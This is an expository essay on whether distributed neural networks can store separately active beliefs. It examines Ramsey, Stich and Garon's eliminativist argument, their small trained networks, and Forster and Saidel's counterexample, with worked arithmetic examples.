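# Neural networks built to store separable beliefs, and the objection that small networks prove little

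## The argument that neural networks leave no room for single beliefs

Connectionism is an approach to studying the mind that models thinking with artificial neural networks, which are sets of simple units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them. It flourished in the 1980s and early 1990s, and today's deep learning grew out of it. Philosophers took an interest because these networks store information quite differently from a list of sentences or a conventional computer's memory. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued from this difference that if human memory works as certain networks do, then there are no beliefs, at least as people ordinarily conceive of them.

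Their argument combines a claim about what people ordinarily take beliefs to be with a claim about how networks store what they have learned. Critics have disputed both claims. Some also argue that the networks in the 1990 paper, which have four hidden units each, are too small to support any conclusion about networks in general.

### Units, weights and training

Each unit in a network has a number called its activation. A modeller sets the activations of the input units to encode a question or a picture, and reads the answer from the output units. Hidden units lie between the input and output units, and stand for neither the question nor the answer. In a feedforward network, signals pass from input units through hidden units to output units, with no loops. Every connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. An active unit raises the next unit's activation if the weight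 between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

In the standard formula, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, one unit's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of their connection. The receiving unit's total is the sum of these influences plus its bias, a number that makes the unit easier or harder to activate. If two units, each with activation 1, connect to a third through weights of 0.8 and −0.3, and the third has a bias of 0.2, its total is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. An activation function then converts this total into the third unit's activation. A step function with a threshold of 0.65 would give 1. Networks that learn usually use a smooth, S-shaped function instead, and a common one, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns 0.7 into about 0.67.

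Nobody needs to choose the weights by hand. In backpropagation, the training method behind the 1990 networks, the weights start at random values. The training program presents an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. For a weight that leads straight into an output unit, the simplest version of the rule is

change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × sender's activation.

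With a learning rate of 0.1, a desired output of 1, an actual output of 0.6 and a fully active sender, the weight rises by 0.04. (Full backpropagation also multiplies by the slope of the activation function, so the function has to be smooth.) The training examples specify only inputs and outputs, so they don't provide correct values for hidden units. Backpropagation therefore works backwards from the error at the output, calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to it and adjusting the weights leading into that unit accordingly. Training goes through the examples repeatedly, typically for hundreds of thousands of rounds of adjustment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*.

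In this procedure, the modeller never decides what a hidden unit responds to. Each example also changes many weights at once, so largely the same weights end up handling all the examples.

### Beliefs, and what it would take for there to be none

In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. That something is a proposition, the content of a declarative sentence, such as that dogs have fur. One person may believe that the train is late while another only fears it. Philosophers call states such as believing, fearing and wanting "propositional attitudes", and they call the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by these attitudes "folk psychology".

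Ramsey and colleagues treat folk psychology as a theory that posits beliefs, much as a chemical theory posits atoms. Like any theory, folk psychology could turn out to be false. Eliminativism is the view that it is so thoroughly false that beliefs and desires, as common sense conceives them, do not exist.

The things a theory describes can exist even if the theory is false. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but astronomers who rejected his account still believed in planets. Physicists replaced an older understanding of temperature but kept temperature, which they identified with the mean kinetic energy of molecules. In other cases people stopped believing in the things themselves, as they did with witches and with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Philosophers call a change of theory ontologically conservative if the old entities survive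 it in some form, and ontologically radical if they do not. (Steven Savitt introduced the distinction in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*.) Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling the two apart. They look in the new theory for something that could be identified with the old entity, and conclude that the entity never existed if every candidate is too deeply different. They concede that this is a judgment call.

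Stich soon lost confidence in this step. A year later, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, which he wrote alone, he argued that no correct theory of reference settles when the things a mistaken theory posits fail to exist, and that eliminativism is therefore very likely neither true nor false. His doubt does not affect the narrower claim that certain networks contain nothing with the properties people ascribe to beliefs. The later exchange over the 1990 networks is mostly about that claim.

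### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues call these properties propositional modularity, a term they took from a 1983 book by Stich. Propositional modularity is the claim that beliefs and other propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, have meaning, and help cause other attitudes and, ultimately, behaviour.

A state is functionally discrete if it can come or go, or be active or idle, separately from other stored states. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. Nobody finds the story incoherent. Discrete beliefs can still depend on one another in some ways, since a person who knew nothing of cars or refrigerators could not have had this belief in the first place. They can also lead to other beliefs. On hearing where the keys are, Henry may or may not conclude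 that they are not in his jacket. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, reasonably adds that beliefs seldom vanish strictly one at a time on any fine-grained way of counting. If Henry no longer believes that the keys are in the refrigerator, he presumably no longer believes that they are somewhere cold, so "nothing else" has to mean nothing beyond such immediate consequences.

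Beliefs also have meaning, and their meaning affects what they cause. Someone who believes that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and then learns that there is snow there, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. This generalisation covers everyone with those two beliefs, however much they differ otherwise. Ramsey and colleagues express this by calling "believes that the train will be late" a projectable predicate, one fit to appear in lawlike generalisations. "Is made of copper" is also projectable, unlike "is in my left pocket".

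The argument depends mostly on the causal part of the definition, which Ramsey and colleagues illustrate with Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel alone, from his belief about the train alone, or from both together. We ordinarily suppose that one of these happened, even if we never find out which. Ramsey and colleagues make the same point about action with a woman named Alice, who wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and could do either at her office. When she goes there, her wish to send e-mail may have played no part on that occasion, though it would have been enough to send her there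 on another.

The philosopher Andy Clark, defending beliefs in networks, proposed testing whether a belief was causally active by asking what would have happened without it. On this test, my belief that there has been a car crash caused me to dial the emergency number if I would not have dialled without it. Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau drew his conclusion from his belief about the train alone. Without that belief, the one about the hotel might well have come to mind instead, and he would have drawn the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part in the inference. I think Stich is right about this simple version of the test, and cases with a spare belief are common. For Ramsey and colleagues, then, a causally active belief is one that helps produce the conclusion on a particular occasion, while other stored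 beliefs that could have produced it do not.

Older computer models of memory fit this picture easily. In the kind of semantic network that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian developed, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can remove one node without changing the rest of the memory. A search may also finish without activating the node for "cats have paws", in which case that proposition played no part in the search.

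Some philosophers deny that common sense is committed to anything so specific. Bogdan (2015), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, holds that no one has shown that everyday talk of beliefs implies a particular design for the mind. Egan accepts something like propositional modularity but denies that it determines how the brain or its computations realise beliefs. Participants in the dispute over the 1990 networks take the commitment for granted and disagree about whether a network can satisfy it.

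### The networks in question

Many neural networks can store separate beliefs. A modeller may assign one unit to dogs and another to fur, and treat a strong positive connection between them as the network's record that dogs have fur. This is localist representation, in which each item has its own unit or small group of units, and it is fully modular. Ramsey and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to networks that meet three conditions.

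The encoding must be widely distributed. Each item is spread over many weights and biases, each weight or bias helps encode many items, and nobody can isolate the part of the network that represents a given proposition.

The individual hidden units must also have no natural interpretation as symbols. A hidden unit in a trained network may respond to a mixture of inputs that no ordinary word describes, so it cannot be treated as a symbol for "furry" or "fish". Ramsey and colleagues call such networks "subsymbolic", a term they borrow from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, and they suspect that these networks typically, perhaps always, store information in a widely distributed way.

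Finally, the modeller must offer the network as an account of psychology, not merely of its implementation. The same word-processing program can run on machines with very different circuits, and an account of the circuits does not compete with an account of the program. Likewise, if a network described only the circuitry on which a mind runs, the mind could still have beliefs at the level of the program. Some connectionists see their own work this way. The argument applies only to models that compete with semantic networks at the same level, where at most one of the two accounts of memory can be right. Because this condition concerns what the modeller claims, inspecting a network's weights could not show whether it holds.

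If Clouseau's memory were a network of this kind, the weights that store the information about the hotel would also store the information about the train, and the computation that ends in "the butler is lying" would use them all. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask which of the two beliefs was active. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, state the principle they see behind this conclusion. If the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so is every other representation they encode. This principle is an extra assumption that does not follow from shared storage alone, though it is plausible at first sight. Stich himself pointed out that an opponent might attack here by showing how to determine which of the propositions a network encodes are active in a given episode and which are inert.

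### A conditional thesis

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if connectionist models of this sort are right about human memory, then eliminativism about propositional attitudes is right too. They do not argue that the models are right, and in 1990 they thought it was too early to say how the models would fare.

The conditional can support two opposite conclusions. Someone already convinced that memory is a distributed, subsymbolic network can conclude that there are no beliefs, while someone who finds it absurd to deny beliefs can conclude that memory is not such a network. Ramsey and colleagues expected Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critics of connectionism, to welcome the argument because it allows the second conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues also use the conditional form to answer anyone who objects that their networks are poor models of human memory. If the models are wrong,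 they write, "we win by default", since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. This is logically correct, but winning that way would achieve little, because it would not help settle whether beliefs exist. The thesis is interesting only if storing information in this way really would exclude separately active beliefs, and one can investigate whether it would by studying networks, without knowing how the brain works.

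William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon published their paper in 1990, with two small trained networks as illustrations. It appeared again in a 1991 collection, so some later authors give that date. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel answered in *Philosophical Psychology* in 1994 with a small network of their own as a counterexample. Ramsey, writing alone, replied that their network does not combine the two required features.

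## The original networks and the inference drawn from them

Network A sorts sixteen short statements about dogs, cats and fish into true and false. Ramsey and colleagues wanted it to do part of the job of a semantic network while storing its information in the distributed, subsymbolic way their argument requires. They call it a tiny toy and never meant it to model any substantial part of human memory.

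### Network A

The network is feedforward, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input unit connects to every hidden unit, and each hidden unit connects to the output, which makes 64 + 4 = 68 weights. The four hidden units and the output unit each have a bias as well, so training sets 73 numbers in total.

The first eight input units encode the animal and the other eight encode the feature, with 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Three of the sixteen statements look like this:

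| Statement | Animal | Feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | 0 (false) |

The ten true statements are that dogs and cats have fur, paws and fleas, that dogs have legs, and that fish have scales, fins and gills. The six false ones are that cats have gills and fins, that dogs have scales and fins, and that fish have legs and fleas.

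The codes are more orderly than they look. Units 1 and 2 are on for every animal, and each animal also has its own pair: 3 and 4 for fish, 5 and 6 for cats, 7 and 8 for dogs. Units 9 and 10 are always off. The features use three more pairs: 11 and 12, 13 and 14, and 15 and 16. Scales, fins and gills use one pair each; fur, paws and legs use two each; and fleas use all three. A single rule about these pairs can give all sixteen correct answers. Anyone can therefore read the input layer, and Ramsey and colleagues do not deny it. They claim that nobody can locate a given proposition in the rest of the network.

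They trained the network by backpropagation until it consistently gave an output above .9 for every true statement and below .1 for every false one. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the standard version, in which the program adds up the error signals from all the examples before it changes any weight, and treats a bias as a weight from an extra unit that is always on. Each adjustment is thus a compromise among all the statements that use that weight.

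### "Dogs have fur" on its way through the network

Unit j's total input is x_j = b_j + Σ_i w_ji y_i, and its activation is y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−x_j)), where b_j is its bias and w_ji is the weight to it from unit i. This notation is close to that of *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989).

"Dogs have fur" turns on input units 1, 2, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15 and 16. The other input units contribute nothing, so each hidden unit's total is its bias plus the weights from those eight units. Ramsey and colleagues report the activations of the four hidden units as (21, 75, 73, 12), evidently in hundredths. If they used the S-shaped function above, the totals must have been about −1.3, 1.1, 1.0 and −2.0.

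The output unit repeats the procedure one level up. Writing v₁ to v₄ for the four weights that lead into it and b for its bias, its total is

b + 0.21v₁ + 0.75v₂ + 0.73v₃ + 0.12v₄.

This total has to exceed about 2.2 to give an output above .9, and for a false statement it has to fall below about −2.2. Two of the hidden units are fairly active here and two are fairly quiet, but all four contribute to the total. No step in the calculation looks up a record that dogs have fur.

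Three animals and seven features make 21 possible statements, five of which were left out of training. Ramsey and colleagues report results for two of the five. The network correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They mention this in reply to critics who say that such networks cannot go beyond what they were taught. It is weak evidence of generalisation, because random guessing would get both right one time in four.

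"Cats have legs" is more interesting because it is the closest Network A comes to Clouseau's inference. Nobody trained the network on that statement, so its answer has to come from weights set by training on other statements. If a person worked out that cats have legs, we could ask whether she relied on her belief that cats have paws or on her belief that dogs, which are similar, have legs. Ramsey and colleagues hold that such questions have no clear meaning when asked about a network like theirs.

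### Network B

To make the point more vivid, Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, in the same way on the same sixteen statements plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs", coded 11110000 11001000. In a semantic network, one could identify the node added for the new proposition. Networks A and B differed in many places throughout their weights, but the researchers could not match any of these differences to the proposition that fish have eggs. They concluded that no identifiable part of Network B stores it.

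This argument is slightly older than the networks. In the 1988 commentary *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich imagined someone who stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante and comes to believe that he did not. A symbolic model can represent the change by adding "not" to a stored sentence. But when a modeller retrains a network to output "no" instead of "yes", weights change throughout it, and in general no stable cluster of elements stands for the proposition both before and after.

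The comparison of A with B is weaker evidence than it seems. Because training starts from random weights, two networks trained on the same sixteen statements would usually end up with different weights too. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections and biases, also leaves every output unchanged but produces differences in a weight-by-weight comparison. Unless A and B began from the same random values, many of the differences between them may be unrelated to what they learned about fish or eggs.

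The code for eggs is also a problem because it turns on units 9 and 10, which are off in all the other statements. In the procedure of Rumelhart and colleagues, a weight changes in proportion to the activation of the unit it leads from, so the weights from an input unit that is always off never change. In Network A, the eight weights from units 9 and 10 therefore keep their random starting values and store nothing. In Network B, only "Fish have eggs" trains or uses them.

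Someone could therefore make Network B reject "Fish have eggs" without disturbing anything else it had learned. For each hidden unit, they would set the weights from units 9 and 10 so that their sum equalled the sum of the weights from units 11, 12 and 14. The input for "Fish have eggs" would then produce the same hidden activations as "Fish have legs", and the output would be "false". The other sixteen outputs would not change, because units 9 and 10 are off in the inputs that produce them.

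So Ramsey and colleagues are mistaken when they write that each weight in such a network carries information about many propositions. The mistake does limited damage to their argument, because those eight weights don't store the proposition by themselves. The output also depends on the weights from the fish units and on everything above the hidden layer, all of which the other statements use too. The problem also affects only the seventeenth statement, and a different code for eggs would have avoided it. Still, they meant the added proposition to be the vivid case, and its effect on the weights is the easiest to find.

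Ramsey and colleagues draw a second conclusion from networks A and B, in a form that Jerry Fodor suggested to them. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur. Training on a few more or fewer statements would produce other networks that also store it, each differing from A and B as much as A and B differ from each other. Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. They conclude that the networks do not form a genuine kind in that theory, although common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine psychological kind.

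All these networks share one describable property, a high output when the input is the code for "Dogs have fur". But that property is a fact about behaviour, and propositional modularity requires an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. It is harder to say whether the networks also share some inner feature. Comparing raw weights cannot settle this, because even networks with the same hidden units would fail to match if those units were in a different order.

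### The inference in steps

The main argument does not need Network B. It runs as follows:

1. The network stores its propositions in a single set of weights and biases. Each proposition is spread over many of these, and each of these helps to store many propositions.
2. Every input, whichever proposition it encodes, passes through the shared weights and biases.
3. So no stored proposition can be active while another is idle.

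This conclusion conflicts with what Stich, in his reply to Clark, calls the principle of individual efficacy. The principle, which follows from propositional modularity, is that there is typically a definite answer to whether a particular belief played a part in a given inference. If step 3 is right, the network contains nothing that could be a belief in the ordinary sense.

In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by Clark, Stich (1994) calls the kind of storage in step 1 "superposed". Step 1 is true of Network A, except for the weights that lead from units 9 and 10.

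Step 2 is too strong if it means that every shared weight is used for every input. Ramsey and colleagues say only that many weights, biases and hidden units play a role each time. "Dogs have fur" uses 32 of the 64 weights that lead out of the input layer and "Fish have scales" uses 24, but they have only eight in common. Only 17 of the network's 73 weights and biases are used for all sixteen statements: the eight weights from input units 1 and 2, the four weights into the output unit, and the five biases.

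The proposition that fish have scales might in a sense count as idle while the network processes "Dogs have fur", since many of its weights are inactive. But their inactivity distinguishes topics more than individual propositions, because the inactive weights from units 3 and 4 are used for all five of the trained statements about fish, and those from units 11 and 12 are also used for statements about paws, legs and fleas.

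Counting weights helps even less when two stored propositions both bear on the answer. "Cats have legs" uses 32 of the lower weights, and shares 24 of them with "Cats have paws" and 24 with "Dogs have legs". The count therefore gives no reason to attribute the network's answer to one of these two propositions rather than the other. The Clouseau example was devised for this sort of case.

Forster and Saidel later attacked step 3. It doesn't follow from the first two steps without an extra principle they identified, that active weights make everything they encode active. In the 1990 paper, the conclusion is slightly different: it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition played a role. Step 3 implies that this question has an answer, and that the answer is the same for every proposition. To rebut the paper's version, a critic must give "active" a clear meaning for networks of this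 kind. Rebutting step 3 also requires showing that, on this meaning, one proposition can be active while another that shares its weights is idle.

### An encoding nobody has noticed

Some early critics replied that the networks might store propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word-processing program may scatter the parts of a sentence across distant memory addresses, linked in complicated ways, so that someone inspecting the memory could hardly tell where the sentence was. But the computer still stores each sentence separately, and someone who understood the system well enough could erase one and leave the rest intact.

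Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to showing that such a hidden encoding is impossible, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. But they put the burden on the critic to show that a hidden encoding is likely, not merely possible.

That is a reasonable demand to make of a critic who can offer only the possibility of such an encoding. But the evidence that no such encoding exists is weak. It consists mainly of looking at the weights and finding no pattern, and the word-processing example shows how little that proves. Ramsey and colleagues also include the impossibility of isolating single propositions in what they mean by "widely distributed". If someone found a hidden encoding in Network A, it would follow that Network A was never widely distributed in this sense. The conditional thesis would survive, but it would lose its example,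 and it would be unclear which networks the thesis was about.

A critic of the 1990 argument needs the separate items in the network to be propositions, such as that dogs have fur, and needs them to make a separate difference to what the network does. A discrete description of the network is not enough by itself. Hinton points out that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and the language used to talk about it. One can always invent a new language in which the same network has local representations, for instance by coining a word for whatever activates the second hidden unit.

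### Hidden patterns and dispositions as beliefs

Other critics suggested that a belief might be the pattern of activation its statement produces in the four hidden units. Each statement produces its own pattern, which can be pictured as a point in four-dimensional space. The point for "Dogs have fur" is (21, 75, 73, 12).

Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs, unlike patterns of activation, last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. You also hold many other beliefs at the same time, whereas a network has at most one pattern of activation at any moment, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while that sentence is its input. This seems to rule out identifying standing beliefs with patterns. Besides, "Cats have gills" also produces a pattern in the hidden units, and the network classifies that statement as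 false, so having a pattern is not enough for believing something.

Stich later raised further doubts about whether such patterns are representations. They change gradually during training, so it is unclear when the network begins to represent something. If the network instead represents it better and better, then this notion of representation comes in degrees, unlike the one in models that store sentences. It is also unclear when a pattern would misrepresent something.

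As a possible repair, the philosophers Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested identifying the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water about, and Network A is likewise always disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) when given "Dogs have fur". A network can have many such dispositions at once. Some philosophers added that the pattern itself could then be the active form of the belief, following the familiar distinction between merely having a belief and currently entertaining it.

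Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but deny that they are discrete. Suppose Clouseau's memory is such a network and its current input is that the butler is lying. The network also has a disposition to respond in a certain way to the proposition about the hotel, and another for the one about the train. Ramsey and colleagues see no obvious way to interpret the claim that one of these two dispositions helped produce the present response while the other did not. They write that in a distributed network, the state underlying one disposition is "functionally inseparable" from the state underlying another.

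This reply is much weaker than their reply about patterns because it relies again on step 3, the assumption that states which share weights cannot act separately. If someone can explain what it is for one of two superposed propositions to be active without the other, dispositions become candidates for beliefs again.

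## Forster and Saidel's counterexample

Ramsey and colleagues' reply about dispositions, like the rest of their argument, assumes that propositions that share weights cannot act separately. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel set out to show that they can. They presented a version of their paper to the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Montreal in 1992, with Ramsey as commentator, and published it in 1994.

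### The principle they attack

*Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* argues against the principle that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, so is every other representation they encode. This principle applies to representations that have exactly the same units and connections. Network A does not quite fit it, because each statement activates a different set of input units, so no two statements use exactly the same weights. To reach their conclusion about Network A, Ramsey and colleagues need a broader principle, that representations act together even if they share only some of their units and connections. But if partial sharing were enough, complete sharing would be too, so a network that violates the narrow principle also violates the broader one.

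Egan finds a different assumption in the same argument, that a representation needs its own part of the network to cause anything. On her reading, Ramsey and colleagues start from the premise that no separate part of the network represents a single proposition, and infer that the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role. The inference needs that assumption, but they give no argument for it. They would have to show that distributed representations are epiphenomenal, meaning they accompany the network's processing without affecting it. Egan notes that the literature on distributed representation does not treat them that way.

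Forster and Saidel take the argument to imply that all the stored propositions are active, while Egan takes it to imply that none is. Either conclusion would rule out the Clouseau case, in which one belief acts while another stays idle. A network in which one superposed item acts without another would refute both conclusions.

### Why one network is enough

The principle covers every network whose representations share units and connections, so a single exception refutes it, even a small or artificial one. In the same way, the number 2 refutes the claim that all primes are odd, even though it is the smallest prime and an unusual one.

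Ramsey and colleagues could retreat to a weaker claim, such as that superposed representations usually act together, or that they always do in networks trained as Network A was. One exception would not refute the first claim, and it would refute the second only if the exceptional network had been trained the same way. But someone would then have to show that the weaker claim is true. Shared storage would no longer be enough reason to say that the propositions in Network A act together, and the 1990 paper offers few other reasons.

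Repeating the demand that critics show that a hidden encoding is likely would not help either. Forster and Saidel are challenging an inference from shared storage to joint activity, and that inference is invalid if a network can have shared storage without joint activity.

A successful counterexample would still leave open whether the propositions in Network A, or in a brain, act separately. It also would not answer some critics' complaint that feedforward networks, like those of 1990, are too weak to model even short-term memory, so the absence of beliefs from them means little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this complaint as one of two kinds of reply to Ramsey and colleagues. The other is that feedforward networks need not lack beliefs. Forster and Saidel give this second kind of reply, which is bolder because they accept the sort of network that Ramsey and colleagues chose.

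### The network and the test of activity

In their abstract, Forster and Saidel promise "a clear, and concrete, counterexample". Egan describes their network as very simple. She reports that a modeller can add or delete a single representation, although the network stores representations in a distributed way. She concludes that a state can be functionally discrete without having its own discrete part of the network.

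In an annotated bibliography, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers writes that, according to Forster and Saidel, connectionist representations turn out to be functionally discrete on an appropriate analysis of causal relevance. Someone who rejects their account of what makes a representation causally relevant can therefore accept every number in the network and still deny that it is a counterexample.

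For causation they cite *Probabilistic Causality*, a 1991 book by the philosopher Ellery Eells. In probabilistic theories of causation, causes make their effects more probable. Roughly, smoking causes lung cancer if smokers are more likely to get it than non-smokers who resemble them in the other respects that matter. Eells separates such general claims from claims about a single case, such as whether one man's smoking caused his cancer. The question about Clouseau is about a single case, because it concerns what moved him on one occasion.

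Applying a theory of this sort to a feedforward network requires a further decision. Once training is over, a given input always produces the same output, so there are no intermediate probabilities to raise. One could keep the input fixed and compare the network with a version that lacks the item. "Raising the probability" then means that the output changes when the item is missing, which one might call the removal test. It resembles Andy Clark's test of what would have happened without a given belief, and Stich's objection about spare beliefs threatens both.

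On the removal test, a representation makes no difference to a network's response to a question about another representation if a modeller can delete it without changing that response. A network of the kind Egan describes would therefore break the principle, provided that the two representations share all their units and connections and that deleting one leaves the response about the other unchanged.

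Forster and Saidel also cite an unpublished 1992 manuscript by Forster and Elliott on a method for analysing how hidden units work in networks trained by backpropagation. Such a method might find structure that nobody can see by looking at the weights.

Other critics at the time looked for discreteness outside storage. In Chalmers's summaries, Hugh Clapin argued in 1991 that connectionist networks have propositional modularity in processing, if not in storage. George Botterill argued in 1994 that active beliefs are discrete patterns of activation, that dispositional beliefs are stored in the weights and are not discrete, and that folk psychology needs no more than this. Both concede that stored beliefs may be inseparable. If Egan describes the network correctly, Forster and Saidel concede less, because adding or deleting one representation changes what the network stores.

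Few philosophers discussed the example. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists eight entries that cite the 1994 paper, including two versions of one article and Ramsey's reply.

### An illustration with four weights

The following network is an illustration devised for this report, not Forster and Saidel's own. It has four input units, one output unit and no hidden units or biases. Each input is 1 or −1, and the output is the weighted sum of the inputs. The network stores two items, each made up of a probe (the input used to retrieve the item) and the correct response to it.

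| | Probe | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Item 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | .5 |

The simple learning rule from earlier can store them. All four weights start at 0, and the learning rate is .25. Probe 1 produces 0 where 1 is correct, so each weight changes by .25 × 1 × 1, which gives (.25, .25, .25, .25). Probe 2 now produces .25 − .25 + .25 − .25 = 0 where .5 is correct, so the rule adds (.125, −.125, .125, −.125). These two components sum to the stored weights, (.375, .125, .375, .125).

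No weight belongs to only one item. An item can be spread out without being superposed, for instance if item 1 had the first two weights to itself and item 2 had the last two, but it would not be puzzling that such items act separately. According to Chalmers's summary, Tim van Gelder argued in 1991 that superposition is the better analysis of distributed representation, and the items in the illustration are completely superposed.

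Subtracting item 2's component deletes the item and changes all four weights from (.375, .125, .375, .125) back to (.25, .25, .25, .25). The table gives the responses of each component and of the two together, including the responses to a third input, (1, 1, 1, −1), which was not used in training.

| Weights | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 alone | 1 | 0 | .5 |
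| Item 2 alone | 0 | .5 | .25 |
| Both items | 1 | .5 | .75 |

Deleting item 2 leaves the response to probe 1 at 1 and cuts the response to probe 2 from .5 to 0. By the removal test, when the input is probe 1, item 1 is active and item 2 is idle, even though the signal passes through all four weights and each weight helps store both items. Given that test, the principle is false of this network.

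Item 2 is idle only in the sense that it has no net effect on the answer. With probe 1 as input, it adds .125 at two of the weights and takes away .125 at the other two. Someone might object that this is not really idleness, and the objection has some force, because an idle proposition in a semantic network need not be involved in the processing at all. But item 2's net effect would remain zero even if it were a hundred times stronger, and when we wonder which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion, we are asking about effects on the answer.

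The last column of the table shows crosstalk, the unwanted effect of one stored item on the response to another. The input (1, 1, 1, −1) matches each probe in three places out of four, and draws half of each item's response, .5 from item 1 and .25 from item 2. If it was meant as probe 1 with an error in the last place, the .25 is interference. Such mixtures are common in this network. Of the 16 possible inputs made up of 1s and −1s, two draw on item 1 alone, two on item 2 alone, eight on both and four on neither. (How crosstalk changes in larger networks is a separate matter.)

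The mixed input also shows how the removal test can mislead. Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever its output is above .2. Without item 2 the output would be .5, and without item 1 it would be .25, so the network would answer "yes" in either case. Applied to the answer, the removal test implies that neither item was active. Yet if both were missing, the output would be 0 and the answer would be "no". Stich made much the same kind of objection to Clark. A better test is how much each item contributed to the total, and here both contributed.

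But the stored weights do not fully determine how much each item contributed. They are also the sum of (.25, .375, .25, .125) and (.125, −.25, .125, 0). This pair gives the same responses to probes 1 and 2 as the original pair, but for the mixed input it assigns the whole .75 to item 1 and nothing to item 2. Excluding the new pair requires something beyond the weights. One could reasonably appeal to how the network learned, or require that an item never respond to an input unrelated to its own probe (one whose place-by-place products with the probe add up to 0).

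This does not rescue the principle, because item 2 contributes nothing to the response to probe 1 on either division. The problem arises with new inputs, where the network combines what it has stored. Clouseau's inference and Network A's answer to "Cats have legs" were both cases of this kind. A defender of separate beliefs must therefore do more than show that each stored item is enough by itself to produce the response to its own probe.

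S-shaped activation functions make it even harder to tell how much each item contributes. If two items each add 2 to a unit's total, its activation rises from .5 to about .88 with one item and to about .98 with both. Whichever item we count first seems to contribute .38, and the other only .10. An item that adds exactly 0 to a unit's total still makes no difference to that unit's activation. But in a network with a hidden layer, an item makes no difference to the output only if it adds 0 at every hidden unit or its effects cancel out later.

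The illustration contains only patterns of numbers, not propositions, whereas beliefs must have meaning. A critic can also accept the arithmetic but question whether the separable component is really what the network uses as a distributed representation. Ramsey raises a question of this kind about Forster and Saidel's network in a published reply to them.

### Folk psychology and connectionism as complementary theories

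Besides defending folk psychology against one argument, Forster and Saidel suggest that folk psychology and connectionism are best understood as complementary theories with different limitations. On their view, the two theories will "co-evolve" in a domain where they overlap, which Forster and Saidel call "normal" psychology.

This goes further than treating a network as the circuitry on which a mind runs, because overlapping theories can correct each other. The four-weight network suggests how this might happen. We usually ask whether Clouseau relied on one belief, the other or both, which assumes that a belief either played a part or didn't. A network with superposed items suggests that beliefs contribute to different degrees, and we could adjust common sense to allow for this without giving up the idea of beliefs.

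Folk psychology and networks might also differ in their limitations. Folk psychology explains why Alice went to her office, but explains little about how she recognises her assistant's face. Networks are good at recognising patterns, and distributed representations survive damage to parts of a network relatively well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But a list of all 73 weights and biases in Network A would be a poor explanation of why a person went somewhere.

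In *What Price Neurophilosophy?*, Saidel (1992) had already defended part of this view against Paul and Patricia Churchland, the best-known eliminativists of the period. The Churchlands pointed to the success of connectionist models at problems in cognitive science and expected such theories to replace folk psychology. Saidel replies that these successes do not challenge folk psychology. He also says their case assumes, without stating it, that folk psychology will not reduce to neuroscience, which means roughly that neuroscience cannot recover folk psychology's explanations.

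*What Price Neurophilosophy?* grants for the sake of argument that the reduction may fail, and compares the case with genetics. Classical genetics explains inheritance in terms of genes and chromosomes, and molecular genetics describes the chemistry involved. Saidel holds that the classical theory does not reduce to the molecular one, but that this is no reason to eliminate it. He cites a 1984 paper by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that the way chromosomes pair and separate best explains why certain traits are inherited independently, and that molecular details would not improve the explanation.

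Egan uses genetics for a similar purpose. She argues that a cause described by one theory need not appear as a distinct cause in a lower-level theory. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says had not been characterised biochemically at the time. This is a poor example, because biologists had known for decades that the disease results from a change in a single amino acid of haemoglobin. Her general point does not depend on this example, but a real case with no distinct cause in the lower-level theory would have supported her point better.

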